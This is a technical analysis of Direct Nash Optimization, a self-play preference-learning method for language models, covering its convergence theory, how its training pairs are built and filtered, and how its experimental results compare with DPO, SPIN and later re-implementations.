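The first term shrinks as the number of iterations grows, but the second does not. With η fixed at 0.5, the second term stays at 0.25, so the bound can never rule out a rival that wins 75% of the time. To guarantee that the mixture converges, the developer has to raise η with the length of the run. The best choice of η gives a margin of √(KL(π ‖ π₁)/(2T)). The bound for fixed η may be pessimistic. Bailey and Piliouras proved that regret vanishes with fixed steps for a related algorithm, online gradient descent, in games with two options per player. In the table, the mixture is much closer to equilibrium than any single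 policy, and its best opponent wins only 57% of the time.

The number of iterations needed is still very large for a language model. If responses have 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a rival's KL divergence from Algorithm 1's uniform starting policy can reach 5,187. It would then take over a million iterations to guarantee that no rival wins more than 55% of comparisons. Starting from a fine-tuned model reduces the divergence for rivals that resemble it, but the bound on a rival's win rate falls below 100% only when T is more than twice the divergence. After six iterations, the bound is below 100% only for rivals with a KL divergence under 3, summed over a whole response. For a 200-token answer, that is an average of 0.015 per token.

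Rosset and colleagues call it unrealistic to deploy the mixture, which includes even the first and weakest model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) says that doing so takes prohibitive amounts of memory and computing time. Swamy and colleagues can replace the mixture with a single policy only if the set of policies is convex, meaning that any blend of two policies is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their output probabilities.

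Rosset and colleagues say that a developer can rely on monotonic improvement and use validation data to pick the best policy from the run. This is sensible, but the convergence proof does not cover the policy chosen this way.

### Theorem 1: how close one round gets to its target

The improvement bound assumes that training reaches the target exactly. Theorem 1 estimates how far a policy learned from N training pairs can be from it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

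average over prompts of TV(π_{t+1}, π\*_{t+1})² ≤ constant · C_t · R_max² · log(|Π|/δ) / N

The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, R_max limits how far a policy can move from π_t, and C_t measures how well the training pairs cover the relevant responses.

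The learned policy still improves on π_t if its total variation (TV) distance from the target is small enough. The two policies' win rates against π_t differ by at most this distance times the spread of the rewards. In the worked update, the rewards range from 0.35 to 0.60 and the target's gain is 0.018, so the learned policy improves on π_t if the distance is below about 0.07.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that a small cross-entropy loss implies a small error in the reward gaps. By a standard result for this loss, the learned policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about log(|Π|/δ)/N. The paper states the inequality for the negative of the loss, which makes it trivially true, but the proof needs it for the excess loss. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the squared difference between the prediction ẑ and the soft target z. Inverting the logistic function bounds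 the difference between the internal reward gap Δ_π and the true gap r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂).

Rosset and colleagues bound the factor by which inverting the logistic function can magnify an error by η·R_max/(1 − σ(1)), or about 3.7·η·R_max. This factor is at least 4, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼, so their bound holds only if η·R_max is above roughly 1.1. For smaller values of η·R_max, the same argument gives 1/η² in the final bound instead of R_max². The correction matters when η is small, because errors in reward gaps are multiplied by 1/η in the policy's log-probabilities.

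The second step turns errors in reward gaps into a distance between policies. By the formula for the target, the difference between the two gaps equals η times

log[π\*_{t+1}(y₁|x)/π_{t+1}(y₁|x)] − log[π\*_{t+1}(y₂|x)/π_{t+1}(y₂|x)]

The first step shows that this quantity is small on average over the training pairs, which come from μ₁ and μ₂. To bound the total variation distance, the proof needs it to be small on average over pairs with one response from the target and the other from the learned policy. The concentrability coefficient C_t is the ratio between the averages of the squared quantity over these two kinds of pairs, so multiplying the first bound by C_t gives a bound for the second kind. Expanding the square produces a cross term equal to twice the product of two KL divergences. This term cannot be negative, so the proof drops it, and the remaining terms are large enough to bound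 the squared distance.

### Realizability, boundedness and exact rewards

Realizability means that the set of available policies contains the soft policy iteration target of every policy the algorithm might reach. Nobody can check whether a network can reweight whole responses by exp(r_t/η) for all prompts at once, although a large network can represent many distributions.

Boundedness means that log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) lies between −R_max and R_max for every response. Rosset and colleagues concede that this assumption is unconventional but note that developers can measure and control the ratio. The log ratio can still be large for long responses because it adds up over tokens. If it averages 0.1 per token, it reaches 50 for a 500-token response, and the bound in the proof contains R_max², which would then be at least 2,500.

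The theorem also assumes a finite set of policies. Rosset and colleagues say similar results hold for infinite sets, but leave out the details. If the finite version is applied directly to a 7-billion-parameter model stored with 16 bits per parameter, log|Π| can be as large as about 78 billion. The DNO experiments used on the order of 100,000 pairs per iteration, so the bound is too large to be informative as a number. It is still useful for showing how the error depends on N, C_t and R_max.

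The theorem also assumes that each of the N training pairs comes with its exact soft target, computed from exact win rates. It doesn't cover noise from annotators or from estimating win rates with only a few opponents.

### Why the theorem favours responses from the current policy

The coefficient C_t is smallest when the training pairs resemble the pairs the proof requires, which come from the target and the learned policy. If these two policies are close, the trainer should sample both responses from a policy close to the target.

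In the worked update, suppose the learned policy closely matches the target and both training responses come from π_t. The pair with the least coverage is a and c. The target produces it with probability 0.542 × 0.240, against 0.5 × 0.2 under π_t, a ratio of 1.3, so C_t is at most 1.3. If the training responses instead come from a model that answers b 98% of the time and a and c 1% each, the ratio becomes 1,300, and the trainer might need a thousand times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

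Sampling from π_t works less well as steps get larger (smaller η). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most e^(1/(2η)), which makes C_t at most e^(1/η) if the learned policy equals the target. This limit is 7.4 for η = 0.5 but about 500 million for η = 0.05. A developer could instead sample from the target by generating responses from π_t and rejecting some of them, but according to Rosset and colleagues, the extra samples needed would roughly cancel the benefit. Sampling from π_t also has the advantage that the same responses serve as the opponents in r_t.

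This differs from fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, where in theory it is better to draw the two responses from two distinct sources. Rosset and colleagues believe their result is the first to show that on-policy sampling is important outside methods that, like PPO, optimise the policy directly.

The theorem does not explain why responses from a stronger teacher would help. One update can raise a response's probability only by the factor above, so a response the student would almost never write is also very unlikely under the target. Adding teacher responses does little harm, though, since C_t rises at most fourfold if each response comes from the student half the time.

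*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) later distinguished two kinds of coverage. Single-policy coverage requires the data to include only the responses that the best policy often gives, while the stronger all-policy coverage, which DPO needs, requires the responses of every candidate policy. In the formal version of Rosset and colleagues' theorem, C_t must hold for every policy that training might return, which is closer to all-policy coverage.

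Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how coverage changes over several rounds of DPO when each round draws a new batch from the latest policy. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target, its samples cover the target better, and the next round's error is smaller. They name DNO among the methods that should benefit from the same effect.

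Let C be the coverage coefficient of the initial policy, ε the desired error and R the limit on the size of the model's parameters. Any method that uses only samples from the initial policy needs on the order of C/ε² pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about C·log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 5, and leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors, the first method needs a million pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, policies that are linear in fixed features, and a reference policy that never changes. DNO meets none of these assumptions, so the result supports its sampling but does not prove anything about DNO itself.

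Kim and colleagues also warn against using the previous policy as the reference, as DNO does. With a fixed reward and exact updates, K rounds multiply each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(K·r/γ), where γ is the KL weight, and the policy collapses onto the single best response. Something similar happens in DNO. If there are only two responses and a beats b 60% of the time, the difference between their win-rate rewards is always 0.1, so with η = 0.5 each iteration multiplies the odds of a by e^0.2. Starting from equal odds, a has a probability of 77% after six iterations and over 99.9% after 50. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because the policy no longer reflects the 60–40 split. But always giving a is the Nash policy of the unpenalised game that DNO sets out to solve, so their objection is really to that choice of game.

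### Errors over several iterations

Theorem 1 covers a single iteration. For a whole run, Rosset and colleagues "expect" but do not prove that the errors of the separate rounds add to SPO's guarantee.

The bound for the mixture shows what a proof would need. If the learned policy π_{t+1} differs from its target, each iteration contributes an extra term:

η · average of log[π\*_{t+1}(y|x) / π_{t+1}(y|x)] over responses y from the rival π

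The errors add up, as Rosset and colleagues expect, but they are averages over the rival's responses, and total variation distance does not control these averages. If training makes a rare response a million times less probable than it should be, the distance hardly changes, yet the error term for a rival that always gives this response is almost 14η. To complete the argument, the training data would have to cover the responses of strong rivals as well as those of the current policy.

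*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* treats robustness to noise as a separate requirement for algorithms of this type. Most analyses assume exact updates. Ideally, noise in the updates would not change the speed of convergence and would only add a constant error proportional to the size of the noise. Rosset and colleagues do not show this for DNO.

### The regularised variant

The version of DNO for the penalised game of Munos and colleagues uses the preference function

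P_τ(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(y ≻ y′ | x) − τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ log[π′(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]

where π and π′ are the two players' policies. Using the blend of π_t and π_ref in the loss is the same as keeping π_t as the reference and subtracting τ log(π_t/π_ref) from the reward. Kim and colleagues propose almost the same correction for training on a fixed reward, where it stops the repeated updates from compounding.

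The last policy is guaranteed to converge only if opponents are sampled from the blend. Sampling opponents from π_t is easier, but the guarantee then covers only the average of the policies. Rosset and colleagues used the unregularised recipe in their experiments, so they tested neither option.

The last policy then converges to the equilibrium of a different game, where π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ) and r is the win rate against π itself. In the cycle with reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the equilibrium for τ = 0.5 is about (0.497, 0.241, 0.262). This is hardly closer to equal shares than the reference, and always answering c beats it 63% of the time. For τ = 0.05 the equilibrium is about (0.351, 0.303, 0.346), and the best opponent wins only 52% of the time. But the bound of Munos and colleagues, 8/(τ²(T+1)), guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.1 only after about 320 iterations for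 τ = 0.5 and 32,000 for τ = 0.05.

### Later work on convergence of the last policy

Other researchers have looked for algorithms whose last policy converges without such a strong pull towards a reference. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* lists Magnetic Preference Optimization and a method based on optimistic mirror descent among recent examples.

With optimistic updates, the policy responds to 2r_t − r_{t−1} instead of the latest reward r_t. This is what the next reward would be if the last change repeated. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the energy then falls at every step, so the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks instead of growing. Their proof requires very small steps and a unique equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. For the three-response cycle, the steps are small enough for the proof when the KL coefficient is about 220 or more,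 while the worked example uses 0.5.

Even then, convergence can be extremely slow. How much each step reduces the energy depends on how much the payoffs vary under the current policy. Near the boundary, the policy gives almost all its probability to a few options, so the payoffs hardly vary and progress nearly stops. The convergence rate contains the factor exp(−1/δ), where δ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable. A language model chooses among an enormous number of responses, so an equilibrium that gave them all some probability would have a tiny δ.

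The guarantee also depends on how distance from the equilibrium is measured. For any number of steps T, there is a game with two options per player in which every policy in the first T steps stays at a total variation distance of at least one third from the equilibrium. But in such games, if the players start from equal probabilities, the largest advantage any rival can have over the best of these policies shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√T. A rival's advantage matters more to a developer than total variation distance, because the Nash policy is meant to be one that no rival beats.

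All these results treat the policy as a table of probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works with a parametrised policy, which is closer to a neural network. It analyses a simple self-play method equivalent to Online IPO, an online relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. The last policy converges with high probability, but the method may be unstable. The proposed remedy, Nash Prox, embeds the self-play updates in a proximal-point scheme, which solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous solution.

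## One training iteration and the large-margin filter

Algorithm 1 needs the win rate of every possible response. DNO-Prct, the version Rosset and colleagues ran, uses six responses per prompt, five from the current policy and one from GPT-4-Turbo. Training starts from a fine-tuned model instead of a uniform policy. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data instead of the mixture.

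### Sampling and rating

At the start of iteration t, the policy π_t writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. Rosset and colleagues sampled each token at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. They also used a top-p of 0.95, so the model drew only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A simple check then automatically labels a response as bad if it repeats the same short word sequences (n-grams) many times.

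The sixth response comes from the teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, which answers every prompt in advance. GPT-4-Turbo is also the annotator. It sees the prompt and all six responses in a single request and rates each response on a rubric that adds up points. Rosset and colleagues adapted the rubric from work on self-rewarding language models, which rate their own answers. A response earns one point for each of these:

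1. It has the form of an answer, and does not just repeat itself or continue the question.
2. It is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete.
3. It covers a substantial part of the question without rambling.
4. It answers nearly all of the question correctly and directly, with few errors and little excess wording.
5. It is entirely correct, covers everything the user asked and is well organised and succinct.
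6. It is also concise, closely tailored to the question and at the level of an expert.

A response that meets none of these gets 0, so there are seven possible ratings. A response with even one factual error should get at most 4. From the third point up, the rubric also penalises wordiness, although responses still grew longer during training. The annotator writes a justification of up to 100 words for each response, then gives the rating.

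Rating six responses in one request covers 15 pairs and costs much less than 15 separate comparisons. In the largest run, rating still cost more than sampling and training combined. Rosset and colleagues also consider side-by-side rating their best approximation to a general preference function, because the annotator can compare the responses as it scores them.

Their Algorithm 2, the formal description of DNO-Prct, has a different rating step. There the annotator compares responses in pairs, and the trainer estimates each win-rate reward by counting:

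r_t(x, y) ≈ (number of the other five responses that y beats) / 5

In the experiments, the rubric ratings replaced these counts. The trainer never calculates a win rate and uses the ratings only to choose training pairs.

### Building the training pairs

Each training pair has a preferred response and a rejected one. The preferred response must be rated at least 5, because Rosset and colleagues wanted it to be good, not merely better than a poor alternative. The rejected response must be rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if the student wrote the preferred response. This exception exists because the teacher's responses rarely scored below 5, and a student response would need a 7 to beat a 5 by two points. The trainer uses every pair that satisfies these rules.

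Suppose the student's five responses to a prompt get ratings of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's response gets a 5. The rules then give ten pairs. A group at the software company Synopsys, which re-implemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, used a narrower exception that gives eight:

| Preferred response | Rejected responses, original rule | Rejected responses, re-implementation |
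|---|---|---|
| Student's 6 | Student's 5, 4, 3, 2 and teacher's 5 | Student's 4, 3, 2 and teacher's 5 |
| Student's 5 | Student's 4, 3, 2 | Student's 3, 2 |
| Teacher's 5 | Student's 3, 2 | Student's 3, 2 |
| Number of pairs | 10 | 8 |

The Synopsys group allowed the one-point gap only when a student response beats the teacher's, reasoning that GPT-4o, their annotator and teacher, tends to rate its own responses highly. Two student responses therefore have to differ by two points, which removes the pairs 6–5 and 5–4.

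Under the original rule, a response can be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. The student's 5 is preferred in three pairs and rejected in another, so the update pushes its probability both up and down.

The margin removes few pairs under the original rule, which neither paper mentions. Of the 15 possible pairs in the example, one is a tie and three contain no response rated 5 or more. The margin excludes only one of the remaining 11, the teacher's 5 against the student's 4. Ratings are whole numbers, so a one-point margin excludes only ties. That one-point margin applied to most of the data, since the student wrote the preferred response in about 50% of the new pairs in the first iteration, 80% in the second and 86% in the third, according to the pair counts that Rosset and colleagues report.

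The threshold of 5 can have a larger effect. If the student's ratings are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the teacher's is 5, the teacher's response is preferred to the four worst student responses. The student response rated 4 appears in no pair, because its rating is too low for it to be preferred and too close to the teacher's 5 for it to be rejected. But the theoretical algorithm would make this response more probable, because it beats all the student's other responses and so has an estimated win rate of 0.8. If the teacher's response had also received a 4, the prompt would have produced no pairs.

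### The update

The policy then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, with π_t as the reference. The coefficient of the log-ratios, η̃, is the β of a DPO implementation. Rosset and colleagues set it to 0.1 or 0.05 after a brief search. The optimizer's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in most experiments, but they had to lower it in later iterations. To limit overfitting, they train on each new pair at most once, in batches of 64. The first iteration of the main run produced about 61,000 pairs, or roughly 950 updates. The updated policy becomes π_{t+1}, which is both the sampler and the reference in the next iteration.

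Training also includes some pairs from earlier iterations, so that the policy does not return to old mistakes. This look-back reuses at most 30% of the previous iteration's training pairs, 15% of those from the iteration before, and so on, halving each time. The new policy does not answer the old prompts again. The Synopsys group calculated these percentages from each earlier iteration's full training set, including the old pairs already in it, so the third iteration of the main run could have combined about 50,000 new pairs with up to 45,000 old ones.

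### Why the loss needs a margin

The DPO loss replaces the soft target of the theoretical loss with 1. Rosset and colleagues justify this with the large-margin filter, since the soft target is closer to 1 when the two win rates are further apart. A large gap alone is not enough, because the soft target never exceeds σ(1), or about 0.73.

Rosset and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying both the reward r_t and the KL coefficient η by a constant c. The ideal next policy stays the same because the soft policy iteration target depends only on r_t/η. The soft target becomes σ(c · gap), which can come as close to 1 as the developer likes, and the loss coefficient becomes η̃ = c · η.

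The price is a looser version of Theorem 1. Its proof magnifies errors in the prediction by a factor that contains 1/(1 − σ(1)), about 3.7. Rescaling by c turns this into 1/(1 − σ(c)), which equals 1 + e^c:

| c | Soft target, gap 0.1 | Soft target, gap 0.6 | Soft target, gap 1 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.993 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.99995 | 22,027 |

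The factor grows because the logistic function flattens out. At c = 5, gaps of 0.8 and 1 give targets of 0.982 and 0.993, so a tiny error in the prediction corresponds to a large error in the gap. The final bound squares the factor, so going from c = 1 to c = 5 multiplies the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee by about 1,600. This is a worst case that comes from pairs with very large gaps. For small gaps, the rescaling makes the targets easier to tell apart.

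Keeping every pair would require a very large c. To reach a target of 0.95, a gap of 0.6 requires c = 4.9, but a gap of 0.1 requires c = 29, which puts the error factor in the trillions. The filter removes pairs with small gaps so that a moderate c is enough.

The filter leaves out the pairs whose preferences DPO would exaggerate most. At the start of an iteration the policy equals its reference, so the prediction ẑ is one half and the DPO loss has a slope of −0.5 for every pair. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out that pairs with rating gaps of one and five points therefore get the same initial weight. With c = 5, the theoretical loss has a slope of −0.45 for a gap of 0.6, which is close to DPO's. For a gap of 0.1 its slope is −0.12, so DPO's is about four times too steep.

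DPO matches the theoretical loss only while the policy is far from the target. When the prediction for a gap of 0.6 reaches its soft target of 0.95, the theoretical loss has zero slope, but DPO still has a slope of −0.05. No margin is large enough to remove this difference, because the soft target is always below 1.

More simply, a filter also protects against wrong labels. Suppose the annotator's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, and ignore rounding. Two equally good responses would be rated at least one point apart 48% of the time, but at least two points apart only 16% of the time. A larger margin therefore removes many pairs in which the preference is only noise. Rosset and colleagues cite earlier work in which clear differences between good and bad responses helped preference models learn. That finding fits both this explanation and the rescaling argument.

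### The size of β

Rosset and colleagues expected the right η̃ to be larger than η because of the rescaling, so the values they used, 0.05 and 0.1, look small. The Synopsys group also used 0.1 and did not vary it. They tried two values of the optimizer's learning rate but note that this doesn't test the argument, because η̃ is a different quantity despite its name in the original paper. Testing the argument would require varying β while keeping the margin fixed, which neither group did.

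The small values imply a tiny η, though neither paper works this out. They do not contradict the theory outright, since nobody chose a value for η. If c is 5 and β is 0.1, then η = β/c = 0.02. When two responses have win rates 0.6 apart, the soft policy iteration target multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by e^(0.6/0.02) = e^30, or about ten trillion. Such a policy almost always gives whichever of its likely answers has the highest win rate. This is close to the greedy rule that Zhang and colleagues rejected as unstable.

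The trained policy probably never reaches the target, which requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 30. Over two responses of 250 tokens each, that is an average change of 0.06 per token. This is possible, but training makes only one pass over the data. If the policy stops short of the target, the number of updates and the optimizer's learning rate limit the step more than the KL penalty does. That would also explain why the later iterations needed a lower learning rate, although there could be other reasons.

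### Ratings are not win rates

The filter measures distance in rubric points, but the argument for it is about gaps in win rate. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* says, a large difference on an ordinal scale is not a calibrated difference in reward, and nobody has measured how well one predicts the other.

The two can even rank pairs differently. Suppose one prompt gets student ratings of 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5 and a teacher rating of 5. Counting ties as half a win, the 6 has an estimated win rate of 1 and each 5 has 0.4, so a one-point gap in rating is a 0.6 gap in win rate. Another prompt gets student ratings of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a teacher rating of 5. Here the 6 has a win rate of 1 and the 4 has 0.6, so a two-point gap in rating is only a 0.4 gap in win rate. The re-implementation's rule would keep this 6–4 pair and discard the first prompt's student 6–5 pairs, although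 their win rates differ more. This mismatch follows from the definitions, and neither group discusses it.

A response's rating may also depend on the other responses rated alongside it. Rosset and colleagues noticed that GPT-4-Turbo rated its own earlier answers slightly lower as the student improved, and they did not know whether this was harmless. The average rating of those answers fell from 4.99 in the first batch to 4.59 in the third. Each batch covered different prompts, so harder questions could also explain the drop.

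The Synopsys group found that GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer ratings than there were responses, or numbered them inconsistently. They discarded these replies, so those prompts produced no pairs. They also always put the teacher's response last, so any position bias in the annotator affects the teacher's response in every request.

Even perfect ratings would not give the rewards that the theory defines, for reasons that go beyond those the two papers list:

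- **Opponents.** The win-rate reward compares a response with samples from π_t, but the counting formula in Algorithm 2 includes the teacher among the five opponents of each student response. If the teacher always wins, the average student response gets a win rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The estimated gap between the teacher and the average student is then 0.6, when the true one is 0.5.
- **Sampling settings.** At a temperature of 0.7, the responses come from a sharper distribution than the one whose probabilities appear in the loss. The opponents are therefore more typical of the policy's favourite answers than the theory assumes.
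- **Old pairs.** Look-back reuses preferences that the annotator expressed about an earlier policy's responses. Suppose an old pair has ratings of 5 and 3, and the current policy usually earns a 6. Both old responses now lose almost every comparison, so their win rates are both near zero and the soft target is near one half. The DPO loss still pushes them apart, and because the reference is new, it starts again at full strength.

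The Synopsys group adds that the samples go out of date even within an iteration, because the policy generates them once, at the start, and then changes with every update.

### No cycles among the responses

The rubric gives each response to a prompt a single number, so the training pairs for one prompt never contain cyclic preferences, the main theoretical reason for DNO. This holds even if the annotator would have given cyclic preferences when judging each pair separately. When responses are rated side by side, a response's rating may depend on the others in the request, but the request still produces one ranking. This limitation follows from the rating format, but Rosset and colleagues don't mention it when they present the side-by-side ratings as a stand-in for general preferences. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* says only that its experiments did not test how the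 method handles intransitive preferences.

An annotator that compared pairs could have produced cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo as a pairwise judge and found non-transitive preferences in all four of its test scenarios. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that ranked responses in pairs were much less consistent than methods that scored each response. GPT-4o's labels for the Nectar dataset had an intransitivity rate of 2%.

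Losing these cycles may do no harm. In both studies the weaker judge (GPT-3.5-Turbo in one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in the other) was less consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell good answers from slightly worse ones and relied on its biases instead. If so, many of a language model's cycles are mistakes, and a single ranking filters some of them out.

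If the ranking of responses is fixed, the win-rate reward still changes with the policy, but higher-ranked responses always get higher rewards. The Nash policy then gives the highest-rated response to each prompt, as a policy trained to maximise the ratings would.

### Tests of the margin

Rosset and colleagues tested filtering in a small experiment with offline DPO, not DNO-Prct. They used UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with several models' answers and GPT-4-Turbo's ratings from 1 to 10. They trained one model for one epoch on all 63,000 pairs and another on the 42,000 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 1 point. The model trained on the filtered data won 11.60% of its AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons, even though it had a third fewer updates. The other model won 9.60%.

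The difference is small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. If the two evaluations are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. The evaluations share the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but each model was trained only once. If the gain is real, it fits both explanations for the filter, because pairs with nearly equal ratings have soft targets far from 1 and less reliable labels. Rosset and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer noisy pairs.

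The Synopsys group varied the minimum margin from one to five rubric points in the full iterative method. The student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GPT-4o was the annotator, and each run had three iterations:

| Minimum margin | Selected pairs | Average rating, preferred / rejected | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.60 | 41.23 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.72 | 42.92 |
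| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 38.99 | 43.54 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.38 | 40.98 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.13 | 41.93 |

The LC win rate changed by only 2.4 points and did not rise steadily with the margin. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.7 points each, so their differences are also within the noise. Every run beat the untrained model, which had an LC win rate of 31.7%.

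According to the rescaling argument, a larger margin should make the DPO loss a better approximation. The sweep shows no sign of this, but it isn't a clean test because the amount and mix of data also changed with the margin. The number of pairs fell by a factor of 80 between the smallest and the largest margin, so a shortage of data might have offset a better approximation. The teacher wrote the preferred response in about 30% of the pairs at margins of one and two, and in 35–38% at the larger margins, while average response length fell from 2,978 to 2,542 characters.

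The result for a margin of five is strange. At the re-implementation's batch size of 32, 1,815 pairs make about 57 updates, yet the LC win rate rose by more than six points. Either the reported number of pairs does not cover all three iterations, or very little training is enough to raise the win rate under this judge.

Differences between training runs may also matter more than the margin. The sweep used separate scripts and a limit of 2,000 steps per iteration. Its run with a margin of two scored 37.7%, while a run with the same margin in the main ablation setup scored 43.9%. That 6.2-point difference is over twice the range of scores in the sweep.

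The sweep had no unfiltered run, but the run with a margin of one was nearly unfiltered. Because ratings were whole numbers, it excluded only ties and pairs whose better response was rated below 5. Its preferred responses were still rated 2.1 points higher on average than the rejected ones. The sweep varied the minimum rating gap, and no run trained a model mainly on pairs with close ratings.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) did train on close pairs, in a study of DPO that picked responses by their reward scores. In most cases the best pairs combined a response two standard deviations above the average reward with one two standard deviations below it. These pairs worked better than matching the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs of responses one and two standard deviations above the average, its LC win rate was 34.63%, significantly lower than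 with wider gaps. No choice of pairs made a model worse than its starting point. The rejected responses in the close pairs were also better than average, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the gap from that of rejecting good answers.

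## The original experiments

Rosset and colleagues tested DNO-Prct in two main experiments. The first ran for three iterations on about 60,000 prompts and compared DNO-Prct with other methods that started from the same model. The second ran for six iterations on about 600,000 prompts and produced the headline win rate of 33%. GPT-4-Turbo was both teacher and annotator in both experiments.

### The starting model and the rival methods

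The student was Orca-2.5, which is Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning on a new collection of the data behind Microsoft's Orca 2 models. The fine-tuning lasted three epochs, or passes over the data, but every experiment started from the checkpoint after the first epoch, which was the weakest. Its LC win rate was 10.76%, compared with 15.29% after the second and 15.90% after the third. Rosset and colleagues give no reason for the choice. Starting from the weakest checkpoint makes every gain over the start look larger, but it does not bias comparisons between methods that share that starting point.

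The prompts came from UltraFeedback, the dataset they also used to test the margin filter. They split it into three parts of just under 20,000 prompts each, one per iteration, so the student never answered the same prompt in two iterations.

Two of the baselines never sampled from the student. Continued supervised fine-tuning trained Orca-2.5 for four epochs to imitate the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, with GPT-4-Turbo's answer replacing any preferred response that another model had written. Offline DPO trained for four epochs on UltraFeedback's own pairs, filtered by margin.

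The other three methods sampled five new responses per prompt from the student and differed in how they chose winners and losers:

- SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) uses no annotator. The teacher's response always wins, and all five student responses lose.
- DNO-Restrictive has the annotator rate all six responses, but trains only on pairs in which the teacher's response wins.
- DNO-Prct trains on every pair that passes the filter, so a student response can win against the teacher's response or against another student response.

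Rosset and colleagues used a variant of SPIN. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the original method takes its preferred responses from the supervised fine-tuning data, whereas they used GPT-4-Turbo's responses.

| Method | Training | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, epoch 1 (start) | – | 10.76 | 6.99 | 6.88 |
| Continued supervised fine-tuning | 4 epochs | 11.62 | 7.96 | 6.92 |
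| Offline DPO | 4 epochs | 19.49 | 18.22 | 7.38 |
| SPIN | 3 iterations | 16.18 | 16.13 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 3 iterations | 21.61 | 19.21 | 7.46 |
| DNO-Prct | 3 iterations | 22.59 | 24.97 | 7.48 |
| Self-Rewarding LM, 70B (for reference) | 3 iterations | not reported | 20.44 | 7.25 |

DNO-Prct had the highest win rate on both measures. On MT-Bench it was slightly behind SPIN, and the three methods that sampled from the student were within 0.09 points of each other.

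### Imitation, fixed pairs and fresh samples

Four epochs of continued fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's preferred responses added less than one point to either win rate, while offline DPO added 8.7 LC points and 11.2 raw points. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from the difference between a good and a bad response than from the good response alone. The gap is large enough to make that plausible, but the imitation baseline was weak. It reached an LC win rate of 11.62%, while two more epochs on the original Orca data reached 15.90%. The imitation run also used a learning rate ten times lower than most of the other runs.

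The gap between offline DPO and DNO-Prct is smaller, at 3.1 LC points and 6.8 raw points. Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the student's own fresh responses works better than training on other models' responses. They add that offline DPO had an advantage, because it went through the full dataset four times while each iteration of DNO-Prct covered only a third of the prompts.

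At the same batch size, DNO-Prct may have made about 65% more updates than offline DPO. The filtered UltraFeedback set in the margin test had 42,000 pairs, so four epochs of offline DPO would be about 168,000 training examples. DNO-Prct produced about 214,000 new pairs over its three iterations, and look-back could add another 64,000. Its pairs also always came from a group that included a GPT-4-Turbo response, and they were rated with a different rubric. The comparison therefore shows that the whole recipe beat offline DPO, but not how much of the gain came from fresh samples.

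SPIN also trained on fresh samples from the student, but its LC win rate was 3.3 points lower than offline DPO's and its raw win rate was 2.1 points lower. Fresh samples were therefore not enough, and the labels mattered too.

The 70-billion-parameter Self-Rewarding LM, built on Llama 2, is a looser comparison. It rated its own responses, whereas DNO-Prct relied on GPT-4-Turbo. Rosset and colleagues report that its judgements agreed with human labels 65% of the time at first and 80% in the last iteration. They attribute DNO-Prct's lead of 4.5 raw points at least partly to better annotations. That may be right, but the two models also differed in size, pretraining and whether they used a stronger teacher's answers. There is no LC figure for the larger model either.

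### When the student may beat the teacher

The most informative comparison is between SPIN, DNO-Restrictive and DNO-Prct, because the three used the same starting model, prompts and teacher.

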